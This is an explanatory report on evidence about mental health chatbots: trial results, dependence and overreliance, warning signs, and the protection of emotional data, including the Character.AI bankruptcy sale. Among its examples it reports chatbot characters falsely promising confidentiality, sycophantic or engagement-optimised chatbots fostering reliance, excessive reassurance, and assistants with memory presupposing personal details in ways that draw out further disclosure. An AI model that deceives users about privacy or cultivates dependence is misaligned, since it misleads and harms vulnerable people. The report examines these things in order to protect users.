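### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained the chatbot Therabot on conversations written to follow good practice in therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report on 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and for the next four they had access without prompts. In all three conditions, symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks.

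Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. Those figures describe the change within the Therabot group, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway.

Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can show whether the chatbot is better than nothing, but not whether it is better than a diary, another chatbot or a person. Heinz and colleagues recommend an active comparison next. Staff also monitored Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, or about once for every seven people using it, and corrected inappropriate replies such as medical advice another 13 times. The result therefore applies to a chatbot supervised by staff, and most wellness apps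 don't have that supervision.

The two lead researchers, Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz, have since co-founded Therabot Labs to bring the chatbot into use. In July 2026, Dartmouth said further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Other chatbots may not do as well. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that one did not help people around the time of pregnancy and birth.

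### Ash and Yuna

Two commercial products have been studied in ordinary use, without a control group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used one of the two, Ash, for up to ten weeks. Two of the four authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. By the last follow-up, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79, but the study's statistical model classified 48% of users as non-responders.

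Everyone in the study started with a score of at least 10 for depression or anxiety, so some of the fall in scores was probably regression to the mean. Hull and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which control groups in therapy research improved by about 16%, and argue that Ash's users improved more. The same 16% is a rough guide to how much of Therabot's 51% might have happened without Therabot.

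The study may understate the rate of harm because it lacks outcomes for some users. Of the 218 people who answered at six weeks, only five (2.3%) had become more depressed, which Hull and colleagues compare with 12% on waiting lists. But the study included only people who completed at least one follow-up, and another 87 of those had no six-week score. If a quarter of the 87 had got worse, the rate would be about 9%.

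Among users who were improving, those who spent more time with Ash had larger drops in depression. This doesn't establish that more use helps, though a company could easily present it as a reason to use the app more. People who feel better may have more energy to talk, and people who get nothing out of the app tend to leave. Only 43% of users held a session in the last four weeks.

*Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from 5,549 Yuna users. Three of the four authors work for Fit Minded, Yuna's paid scientific team. Users rated their mood and stress on sliders before each session and could do so again afterwards.

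| Change in users' ratings | Mood | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| From before a session to after it | 0.55 standard deviations better | 0.56 better |
| From one session's starting point to later ones | 0.009 better | 0.011 better |

The figure in the second row is close to zero. If it describes the change per session, ten more sessions would add about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the average user had only 3.4 sessions. The figure in the first row may be too high, because the second rating was optional and people who left annoyed may have skipped it. PAIR's users also mostly rated themselves better after a conversation.

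Yuna's figures show how a chatbot could be soothing and habit-forming without helping much. If Ruth arrives just as stressed every evening and leaves calmer, the relief rewards her for coming back, while her life stays the same. The same ratings would also fit a modestly useful tool, since an hour's relief is worth having. Before-and-after scores for each session aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so a developer has to compare the starting scores over months.

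### What the meta-analyses add

Pooled controlled trials show smaller effects than Ash's 0.93. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 randomized trials with 6,089 participants. In the short term, chatbots improved both depression and general anxiety by 0.29 standard deviations compared with control conditions. If scores varied as much as they did among Ash's users, that would be a little under 2 points on the PHQ-9. A randomly chosen chatbot user would have a better score than a randomly chosen control about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

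For most outcomes, He and colleagues found no significant long-term effect. The long-term estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.39, and a few small trials can easily miss an effect of 0.2, so this doesn't prove that the benefit disappears. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, reports that 13 of the 32 trials had a high risk of bias, and its list of durations shows that about two-thirds lasted six weeks or less. The searches ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the trials provide little evidence about chatbots that hold open-ended conversations.

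More recent pooled results for chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy disagree. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an effect on depression of 0.55 standard deviations across 27 trials, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Its prediction interval, the range in which a new trial's true effect would probably fall, runs from a benefit of 1.23 to a harm of 0.13. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect on depression of 0.40 across ten studies and an effect on anxiety of almost exactly zero across eight.

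A purpose-built chatbot probably gives some people modest relief from depression for a few weeks. No one knows whether the benefit lasts through a year of tracking.

### Testing whether memory helps

None of these results isolates the effect of memory. The Therabot trial compared people using a whole chatbot with people on a waiting list, and the Ash and Yuna studies compared the same users over time. *Tailored to you* and *MEM-STRESS* come closer, but the first mainly measured how people judged the chatbot, and in the second the version with structured memory also had data from wearable devices.

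A trial of chatbot memory would randomly assign people to three versions with the same model and instructions, and keep the model unchanged throughout. The first version would use the full emotional history, the second would remember only practical facts such as a name and job, and the third would start each conversation with no memory. The second version matters because users may benefit from being recognized even if the mood record adds nothing.

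The trial would also need a group with no chatbot. Without one, it could find that the version with memory does better than the version without, but miss that both do harm. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a similar structure in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only.

Researchers should measure symptoms with questionnaires at fixed times rather than use the chatbot's inferred mood, which stored facts can distort. They should also analyse everyone they assigned to each group, including people who quit. If the chatbot's memory keeps unhappy users from quitting, comparing only the users who remain would make memory look worse than it is.

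The number of people needed depends on the expected effect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Memory is only one part of a chatbot, so its effect is probably smaller than that of the whole chatbot. For a *d* of 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group, or 560 if 30% drop out. With four groups, the trial would need about 2,240 people, more than ten times as many as the Therabot trial.

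The same trial could test dependence. After six months, the researchers could turn off memory for a month for a random half of the full-memory group, with advance warning, and see whether their mood, sleep and contact with other people change. Staff would need to be on hand, since some people might become distressed.

### Four different things called dependence

People use "dependence" for several things that can occur separately.

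| | Probably harmless | Probably a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Ruth writes every night in a bad month, then less | She writes for hours and sleeps less |
| Attachment | She is fond of the chatbot and would miss it | She can't calm down when it is unavailable |
| Displaced human contact | She no longer texts friends at 2 a.m. but still sees them | She stops telling her brother anything |
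| Delayed care | She uses it while waiting for an appointment | She cancels the appointment because she has the chatbot |

The right-hand column describes overreliance, which means depending on a chatbot where something else would serve better. Time spent in the app can't show which column someone is in. Therabot's users averaged about six hours with it over the study. Ash's users averaged nine, with a standard deviation of 11.5 hours, so a few must have used it far more than the rest.

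Attachment is common and not obviously bad. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 26 adults use the mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa for four weeks. Eighteen, including people with higher and lower wellbeing, formed at least a light bond with one of them. In human therapy, a good relationship between client and therapist correlates with better results (about 0.28 across nearly 300 studies). Similarly, Ash users who felt a stronger alliance in week two improved more by week six, though some may have felt warmly towards Ash because they were already improving.

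Attachment can also be a problem when the service ends. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some Therabot users had formed an alliance with the chatbot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots displace contact with other people. Ash's users reported less loneliness and more social support after ten weeks, but the study had no control group. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running experiment in which sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real social lives and less inclined to seek advice from close friends and family. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause, but it concerns chatbots that agree too readily. A chatbot that asked Ruth whether she had called her brother might have the opposite effect.

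Delayed care could do the most harm, but it has the weakest evidence. To measure it, researchers would need to know when someone first needed help, when they got it, and when they would have got it without the chatbot. Most of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody, which is concerning, but they might not have told anyone without a chatbot either.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested how different ways of using ChatGPT affect loneliness and dependence. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

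At first, people using voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. A company therefore can't assume that steering people away from talking about their feelings will prevent dependence, or that a general assistant is safe because people mostly use it for work.

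In every group, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomized the type of conversation but left the amount of use largely up to participants. The finding therefore doesn't establish that heavier use made people lonelier, although it is the one most often taken as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left the average person lonelier than no chatbot would have.

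### Heavy use and loneliness

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, which is enough to produce a correlation between loneliness and heavy use. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely. If 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, 60 of the 140 heavy users (43%) will be lonely, compared with 16% of the 860 light users. Heavy users are far more likely to be lonely in this example, although the chatbot has not changed anyone's loneliness.

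Chatbot use could also cause loneliness, if evenings with the chatbot replace evenings with friends. Each could also increase the other. Ruth might write more because she is lonely, see fewer people because she is writing, and then have more reason to write. Something else, such as a break-up or a move to a new city, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

Following people over time helps, because researchers can check whether a rise in use comes before a rise in loneliness or after it. A better test would randomly vary the amount of use. Researchers can't easily force people to chat more, but they can send daily prompts to half of them. Then

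effect of one extra minute a day = difference in loneliness between the groups / difference in daily minutes between the groups.

If prompts raise average use from 10 to 20 minutes and loneliness by 1 point, each extra minute adds 0.1 points. This estimate is valid only if the prompts affect loneliness through use alone. The daily message itself may comfort a lonely person, which would make the extra use look less harmful than it is.

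### What being remembered may do

Relationship research gives reason to expect memory to deepen attachment. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, argue that human relationships deepen as two people build a shared history, and that poor memory limited this in chatbots. They cite a sample of comments by users of Replika, a companion app, who were frustrated at having to remind it of their names and interests. Today's memory systems remove much of that obstacle.

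One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind it, he said the companion had been "lobotomized". He tried to recreate her on another platform and called the result "a xerox of a Xerox". His distress suggests that the accumulated history mattered to him, but the model's manner had also changed, and we can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

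The idea that a chatbot's memory increases attachment is an inference from human relationships and a few users' accounts. The effect may be small, since people bonded with Woebot and Wysa, which had little memory. The idea that a long history makes leaving harder is also an inference. A user who has spent a year explaining her family to one chatbot would have to start again with another chatbot or a new therapist. A summary in her own words that she could take to either would make leaving easier.

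Memory could also reduce dependence. A chatbot that remembers that Ruth felt better after swimming with a friend can suggest she do it again, while one without memory can only offer another conversation.

### Accounts from users and therapists

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most began by using the chatbots for emails, coursework or planning, and drifted into talking about their relationships and worries. One noticed this shift only when she asked herself, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

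The sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One man described "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back. Another participant said that the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, and that a human therapist later resolved the problem. Several had told the chatbot to stop asking questions, but it still replied with a last word. The interviews show how reliance can develop, but not how often, because the study recruited only people who already used chatbots this way.

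The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed set their own limits on using chatbots. They found them useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but not for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Many drew on their experience of therapy to set these limits, and a first-time user would not have that experience.

Therapists worry most about constant availability. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of practice, told Valley News that he is available to patients for emergencies but deliberately not for every question, because he thinks round-the-clock access can create dependency. Heinz replied in the same article that over-dependence comes up in human therapy too. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) had eight professionals try Wysa and Replika, who also saw a risk of dependence. These professionals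 were predicting, since they had spent as little as ten minutes with each chatbot and had no dependent users to observe.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same scripted messages to therapists and to chatbots from 2024, then counted what each did.

| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
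|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

Someone with anxiety may need more reassurance each time, so a therapist will often hold back to help the person learn to tolerate the doubt. A chatbot that reassures Ruth whenever she asks could maintain the worry it is meant to relieve. The models Scholich and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and they didn't measure what happened to anyone who received the replies.

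### Do warnings work?

A warning about the chatbot's limits is the easiest response to overreliance. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 768 college students. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot that included a privacy assurance, a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care, both, or neither. The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

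| Average rating | Neither | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of overreliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Intention to use the chatbot appropriately | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

The warning lowered the overreliance score by about 0.5 points, averaged over the versions with and without the privacy message, while the privacy message lowered it by about 0.15. On its own, the privacy message made students more willing to use the chatbot without making them more aware of its limits. A company that advertises its chatbot's privacy should therefore explain the chatbot's limits in the same place.

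Zhang and colleagues measured intentions minutes after the students had read the text, and nobody used a chatbot. The text included a warning to contact a professional when distress was severe, and the researchers then asked students whether they would, so some of the effect may be students repeating what they had just read. Vecchione's participants already knew about the risks and kept using chatbots, so a warning on the first screen may do little for someone who has used the chatbot every night for six months.

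### Warning signs and responses

A developer has to choose what counts as success before choosing warning signs. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from 5 to 23 over six generations. By that measure, a user who can't stop talking to the chatbot counts as a success. Heinz says his team optimizes Therabot for wellbeing and never for engagement for its own sake.

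The signs below are inferences from the evidence above. A developer would have to check them against users' own reports before relying on them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rises for weeks while scheduled mood ratings stay flat | A hard month | Show both trends and discuss other help | Yuna's ratings between sessions |
| The same worry returns for reassurance several times a day | New information | Ask what she made of the last answer | Therapists reassured less than chatbots |
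| She says goodbye, then answers another question | She had more to say | End without a question | Interviews |
| Sessions move into her usual sleeping hours | Shift work or a new baby | Ask about sleep and offer to stop for the night | Diaries of long sessions; no test of this sign |
| She says she skipped a friend or an appointment because she had the chatbot | The cost, or a bad experience | Ask why, and help her rebook or write to someone | The vignette study's questions, not behaviour |

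Asking about the last sign directly is better than inferring it from what a user mentions. If Ruth stops mentioning her brother, she may just have nothing to report about him. The chatbot could ask her once a month how often she has seen people she likes, whether she has put off getting help, and how she would feel about a week without the chatbot.

Ruth could also check for herself by taking a planned two-week break from the chatbot while still rating her mood at the same times as before. Two weeks of ratings are too noisy to prove much about benefit, but finding that she can't last three days would be some evidence of dependence. Nobody should suggest a break to a user who has recently had suicidal thoughts.

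### Limits for people with no other support

Stronger measures, such as a daily time limit, would reduce heavy use almost by definition, but they might also take away the only support some people have. One of Vecchione's participants could not afford a $200 therapy session or the reduced rate she was offered. Another wished she had a person to talk to, but said, "I don't." Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States. For most of their participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it, so what looks like overreliance may partly result from a shortage of care.

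This is a convincing objection to a fixed cut-off. For someone with no alternative, the relevant comparison is with nothing, and Therabot did well in that comparison. But a lack of alternatives doesn't make a chatbot good for someone. A person with no friends nearby has the most to lose if a chatbot takes up evenings when they might have met some. Vecchione and colleagues themselves argue that companies should change designs that encourage reliance, since users who lack other care can't easily refuse those designs.

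The milder responses in the table mostly avoid the dilemma. Ending a conversation without asking another question takes nothing from a lonely user, who can write again. Asking about other people in the user's life or offering to help find low-cost care adds support before removing any. If a company does want a time limit, it should exempt anyone who has recently disclosed suicidal thoughts and test the limit on a random group first. The test should measure whether users in that group slept more, saw more people or sought care, because they might have moved to another chatbot with no limit and no record of their history.

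Companies also close products and retire models, which can cut off every user on the same day. Heinz's team plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study. A commercial service could do something similar by giving notice, letting users keep their history and helping them decide who or what to turn to next.

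## Protecting emotional data

When a chatbot company closes, it may hold years of its users' conversations, and a bankruptcy court can allow it to sell them. A sale or leak can reveal anything the company kept, which is usually more than the chat on the user's screen.

### Where one message goes

Suppose Ruth writes to a chatbot with memory, "I cried in the car before work again." The chatbot could store that sentence, or something derived from it, in five places.

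| Copy | What it might contain | Who could see it, besides Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Her exact words, the time and her account | Anyone with her unlocked phone, staff with access, the company that supplies the language model |
| Summary | "Ruth often cries before work" | The same staff, and anyone who opens the app's memory page |
| Inferred label | "Sadness 0.8, possible depression" | Staff and the software that decides on alerts or advertising, but often not Ruth |
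| Backup | All of the above, as they stood that night | Engineers who restore systems, or an intruder who reaches the backups |
| Third party | The full text, or only the fact that her phone opened a mental health app | An analytics or advertising company, a clinic, a buyer of the business |

A court could order the company to produce any copy it holds. The summary also changes what Ruth said by replacing "again" with "often". Third parties can learn a lot from very little data. An advertising company can guess that she is depressed just from knowing that her phone opened a depression app at 1 a.m. on four nights.

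### Why deleting a chat may leave its summary

Jewell recommends storing events separately from the raw transcript, so that someone can correct or remove an event without altering the transcript. But this also means that deleting the transcript may not remove the stored event. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024, it told users that deleting a chat did not erase the memories ChatGPT had made from it, which they had to delete separately.

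Software can delete a chat and the memories made from it if each memory is linked to the messages it came from, but it also has to rewrite any summary that used the chat.

Deleted conversations are harder to remove from scores. Under Mind Companion's smoothing rule, each new session makes up 40% of the long-term score, and every later session multiplies that share by 0.6. If Ruth deletes a conversation three sessions later, it still accounts for 0.4 × 0.6³, or about 9%, of her sadness score. The system can remove that share only by recalculating the long-term score from the other sessions, so it must have kept each of those sessions' scores.

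If Ruth deletes the memory but keeps the chat, a background process that rereads old chats could create the memory again. Backups may also keep data she has deleted until they expire on their own schedule. A model trained on her chats may retain traces of them after every copy is gone.

### Why a wrong label can do harm

Ruth never said she was depressed, and she may not know that the label exists. If an insurer or the opposing lawyer in a custody case obtained her record, they would see the label but not how rough the method behind it was. Labels are also easier to use than conversations, because anyone can filter a column of scores without reading millions of chat histories.

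According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score for users it has flagged. If scores like these came from a detector with 99% specificity, like the middle one in the earlier example on suicide risk, it would wrongly flag about 210,000 people across 21 million accounts, and a buyer would receive their scores along with the correct ones.

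Disputing a label can also require users to disclose more. To show that "possible depression" is wrong, Ruth might have to explain that she recently had a miscarriage or started a new medicine.

### How the record grows more revealing

A chatbot's use of memory can lead people to disclose more, even when nobody designed it to. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, including age, occupation, income, disability and health insurance. Each simulated user then asked an assistant for ordinary help in 80 conversations of up to ten turns.

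In one condition, the assistant read summaries of earlier conversations before replying. In the other, the system still wrote and kept summaries, but the assistant did not read them before replying. After every fifth conversation, the model behind the assistant read the whole record and predicted all 24 attributes. Leakage is the share it predicted correctly, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Both conditions kept the same kind of record, so any difference in leakage came from how memory changed the conversations.

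| Model | Leakage after 80 sessions, with memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

The gap generally grew over time, although early in the run memory sometimes reduced leakage by shortening conversations. Even at the end, memory added only five to eight percentage points to leakage that was already at least 50%. Some of that 50% comes from guesses that need no record, such as guessing that an American has health insurance, because most do. But much of the exposure comes from keeping a long record at all.

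The extra leakage came from a loop. In one example from the simulations, it went like this:

1. The user mentions changing shifts, and the system records it.
2. In a later conversation, the assistant's reply takes the shift work for granted.
3. The user confirms it and adds a detail.
4. The system records the confirmation and the new detail.

With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies carried forward something from an earlier session. Users revealed the exact value of an attribute in their opening messages, written before the assistant had said anything, about equally often with memory (21.2%) and without it (20.5%). In later messages, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without it. This is good evidence that the assistant's replies caused the difference.

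The loop also reinforced itself. Kaneko and colleagues removed everything the assistant said about certain attributes for ten sessions. During those sessions, users gave exact values for the first time for 37 per 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 per 1,000 where the team left the replies unedited. That reduction was 2.3 times what the team would have expected if each mention affected only the user's next message.

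Users had no good way to protect their information. Correcting a wrong value revealed the right one, and a wrong value that they let pass often stayed in the record. Refusing to discuss the subject could also reveal the answer. In runs where a filter stopped users from stating their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the system's next guess shifted towards "not covered", which made it right more often for people without insurance and wrong more often for people who had it.

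Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real people, who each had 30 conversations about their own lives. The assistant's memory was switched on or off every five sessions, and participants agreed not to state any of eight attributes directly. The system first guessed an attribute correctly 31 times with memory on and seven times with it off, and all eight people showed a difference in the same direction. The ratio probably exaggerates the effect, because a session with memory could build on hints from sessions without it. For seven participants, the system correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

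### Telling the assistant not to presume

The best remedy Kaneko and colleagues tested was a short instruction telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. They tried it on Qwen and DeepSeek. Qwen's leakage fell from 56% to 51%, close to the 50% without memory. On average, the two models stayed as helpful as before and kept most of the continuity between conversations that memory had added. Stripping personal details from users' messages or from the stored summaries also reduced leakage, but lost most of that added continuity.

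The instruction worked less well against a stronger model. When Kimi K3 read Qwen's records, it correctly guessed 62% of attributes with memory, 58% with the instruction and 53% without memory. The instruction also deletes nothing, so about half the attributes remained guessable.

None of the 24 attributes was emotional, so applying these results to feelings is an inference, though a plausible one. Ruth says she dreads Mondays, and a month later the chatbot begins a reply with "Since work has been getting you down". She answers, "Yes, and I've started drinking to get to sleep." Her record now contains something more sensitive, although the chatbot never asked about alcohol. Moods might behave differently from census attributes, however. They change, so later entries may replace a wrong one. But they are also harder to check than a person's age, so Ruth may go along with a wrong description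 more readily.

The remedy is also awkward for a mood tracker, because a chatbot that never mentions stored feelings can't show Ruth her patterns or follow up after a crisis. It could keep stored feelings out of ordinary conversation and ask open questions such as "How was your week?", which did not count as mentions in the study. It could show patterns only when she asks, and make an exception for safety.

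### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stores every exchange on its servers.

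Some of those characters had promised confidentiality. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI's policy allowed it to transfer personal data if the company was sold. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. A language model can produce a promise of privacy that has no basis in its maker's policy. Developers should therefore give chatbots a fixed, accurate answer to questions about privacy, and test that they use it.

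The old wording matters because US bankruptcy law restricts sales that would break a company's promise not to pass on customers' personal data. A court can approve such a sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had the chance to examine it, and only if no one shows that the sale would violate other laws. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court in this case ordered such a review, and the ombudsman is Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

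In November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered the day before. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the firm's backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. The contract required the court's order to allow the transfer of users' chats without their further consent. Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

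Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. They said the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

The same bidder won the auction with a bid that Character.ai values at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, The News International, 2026). Chat histories will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court still has to approve the sale. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December,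 and the sale is expected to close around 31 December.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and argues that the chats have to move so that users can keep their characters and histories. That is a fair point for people who still use the app. But the company has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least nine million of the 21 million US accounts are inactive, and their owners gain nothing from the transfer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. Active users could do so the next time they log in, and the company could delete everyone else's chats.

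Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession, but it may not cover someone who is 19 now and wrote the messages at 16, or a child who gave a false date of birth. It also does not protect adults who wrote about a crisis. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' argument that the law protects chats people created as minors and chats with sensitive content.

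Saubestre says the old privacy policy binds the buyer unless users consent to a change, but the attorneys general read the November contract as freeing the buyer from it. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but users would be much safer if the court wrote those standards into its order.

### Advertising, fines and court orders

Emotional data can also leave a company that is doing well. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, promised to keep users' health information private, but in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had shared email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It had uploaded more than seven million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to its own users. BetterHelp scrambled the addresses first, but Facebook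 could still match them because it scrambled its own users' addresses in the same way. Even without therapy transcripts, the list was sensitive because being on it suggested that a person had sought counselling.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to ask companies that received the data to delete it.

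Chatbot companies can also use chats to target advertising without sharing them with advertisers. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads in most countries, though it said it would exclude subjects such as health. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that advertisers would not see chats and that ads would not appear near conversations about mental health. These exclusions depend on software recognising the subject, and a message such as "I can't sleep since we split up" might be classed as health, relationships or an interest in sleep products. If an advertiser targets an ad at people who sleep badly, it also learns that anyone who clicks probably sleeps badly.

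The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in the Character.AI sale that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks. Collecting the data without a proper basis was enough to break European law, so this case, unlike the BetterHelp case, did not depend on any sale or leak.

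Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The duty to save new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names gives someone like Ruth limited protection because, as Saubestre notes, detailed chats over several months can identify a person even without a name.

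### Which health privacy laws apply

| Law | When it covers a chatbot | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the main US health privacy law | When a healthcare provider or insurer supplies it, or a company runs it for them | Limits on use and disclosure, security duties and a right to see records |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | When a company offers it to people in the EU | Usually explicit consent for health data, and rights to see, correct and delete it |
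| Washington's My Health My Data Act | When a company does business in Washington State or aims its product at people there | Separate consent for collecting and sharing health data beyond what the service needs, and signed permission to sell it |

Whether HIPAA protects information depends on who holds it, not on how sensitive it is. HIPAA would normally protect Ruth's sentence about crying in the car if she typed it into a supervised chatbot from her clinic, but not if she typed it into a general assistant or a wellness app she had downloaded herself. The FTC can still act against companies that break their privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. Federal law also restricts sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's permission.

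The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal someone's physical or mental health. "Tired again today" probably isn't health data on its own, but a year of low mood ratings with a depression score attached almost certainly is. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's highest court held that the special protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that its depression label was only a guess.

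The Washington law is explicit about inference. It covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. A company that receives a valid deletion request must also tell those with whom it shared the data, and has up to six months to clear its backups. People can sue under the law, which they can't do under HIPAA. (The next section covers laws that limit AI therapy and emotion recognition.)

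### What each protection costs

Every way of protecting Ruth's history removes something that the chatbot could have used.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on her phone | The company can't sell, leak or hand over a history it doesn't have | She may lose the history with the phone, and staff can't review it in a crisis |
| Short retention | Old messages are no longer there to expose | The chatbot can't compare this winter with the last |
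| Separate consent | Agreeing to chat doesn't mean agreeing to mood scores, training or advertising | Some people refuse, and too many requests lead others to click without reading |
| Viewing, correcting and deleting | Wrong entries no longer follow her around | Deletions leave gaps, and people may remove the entries that matter most |

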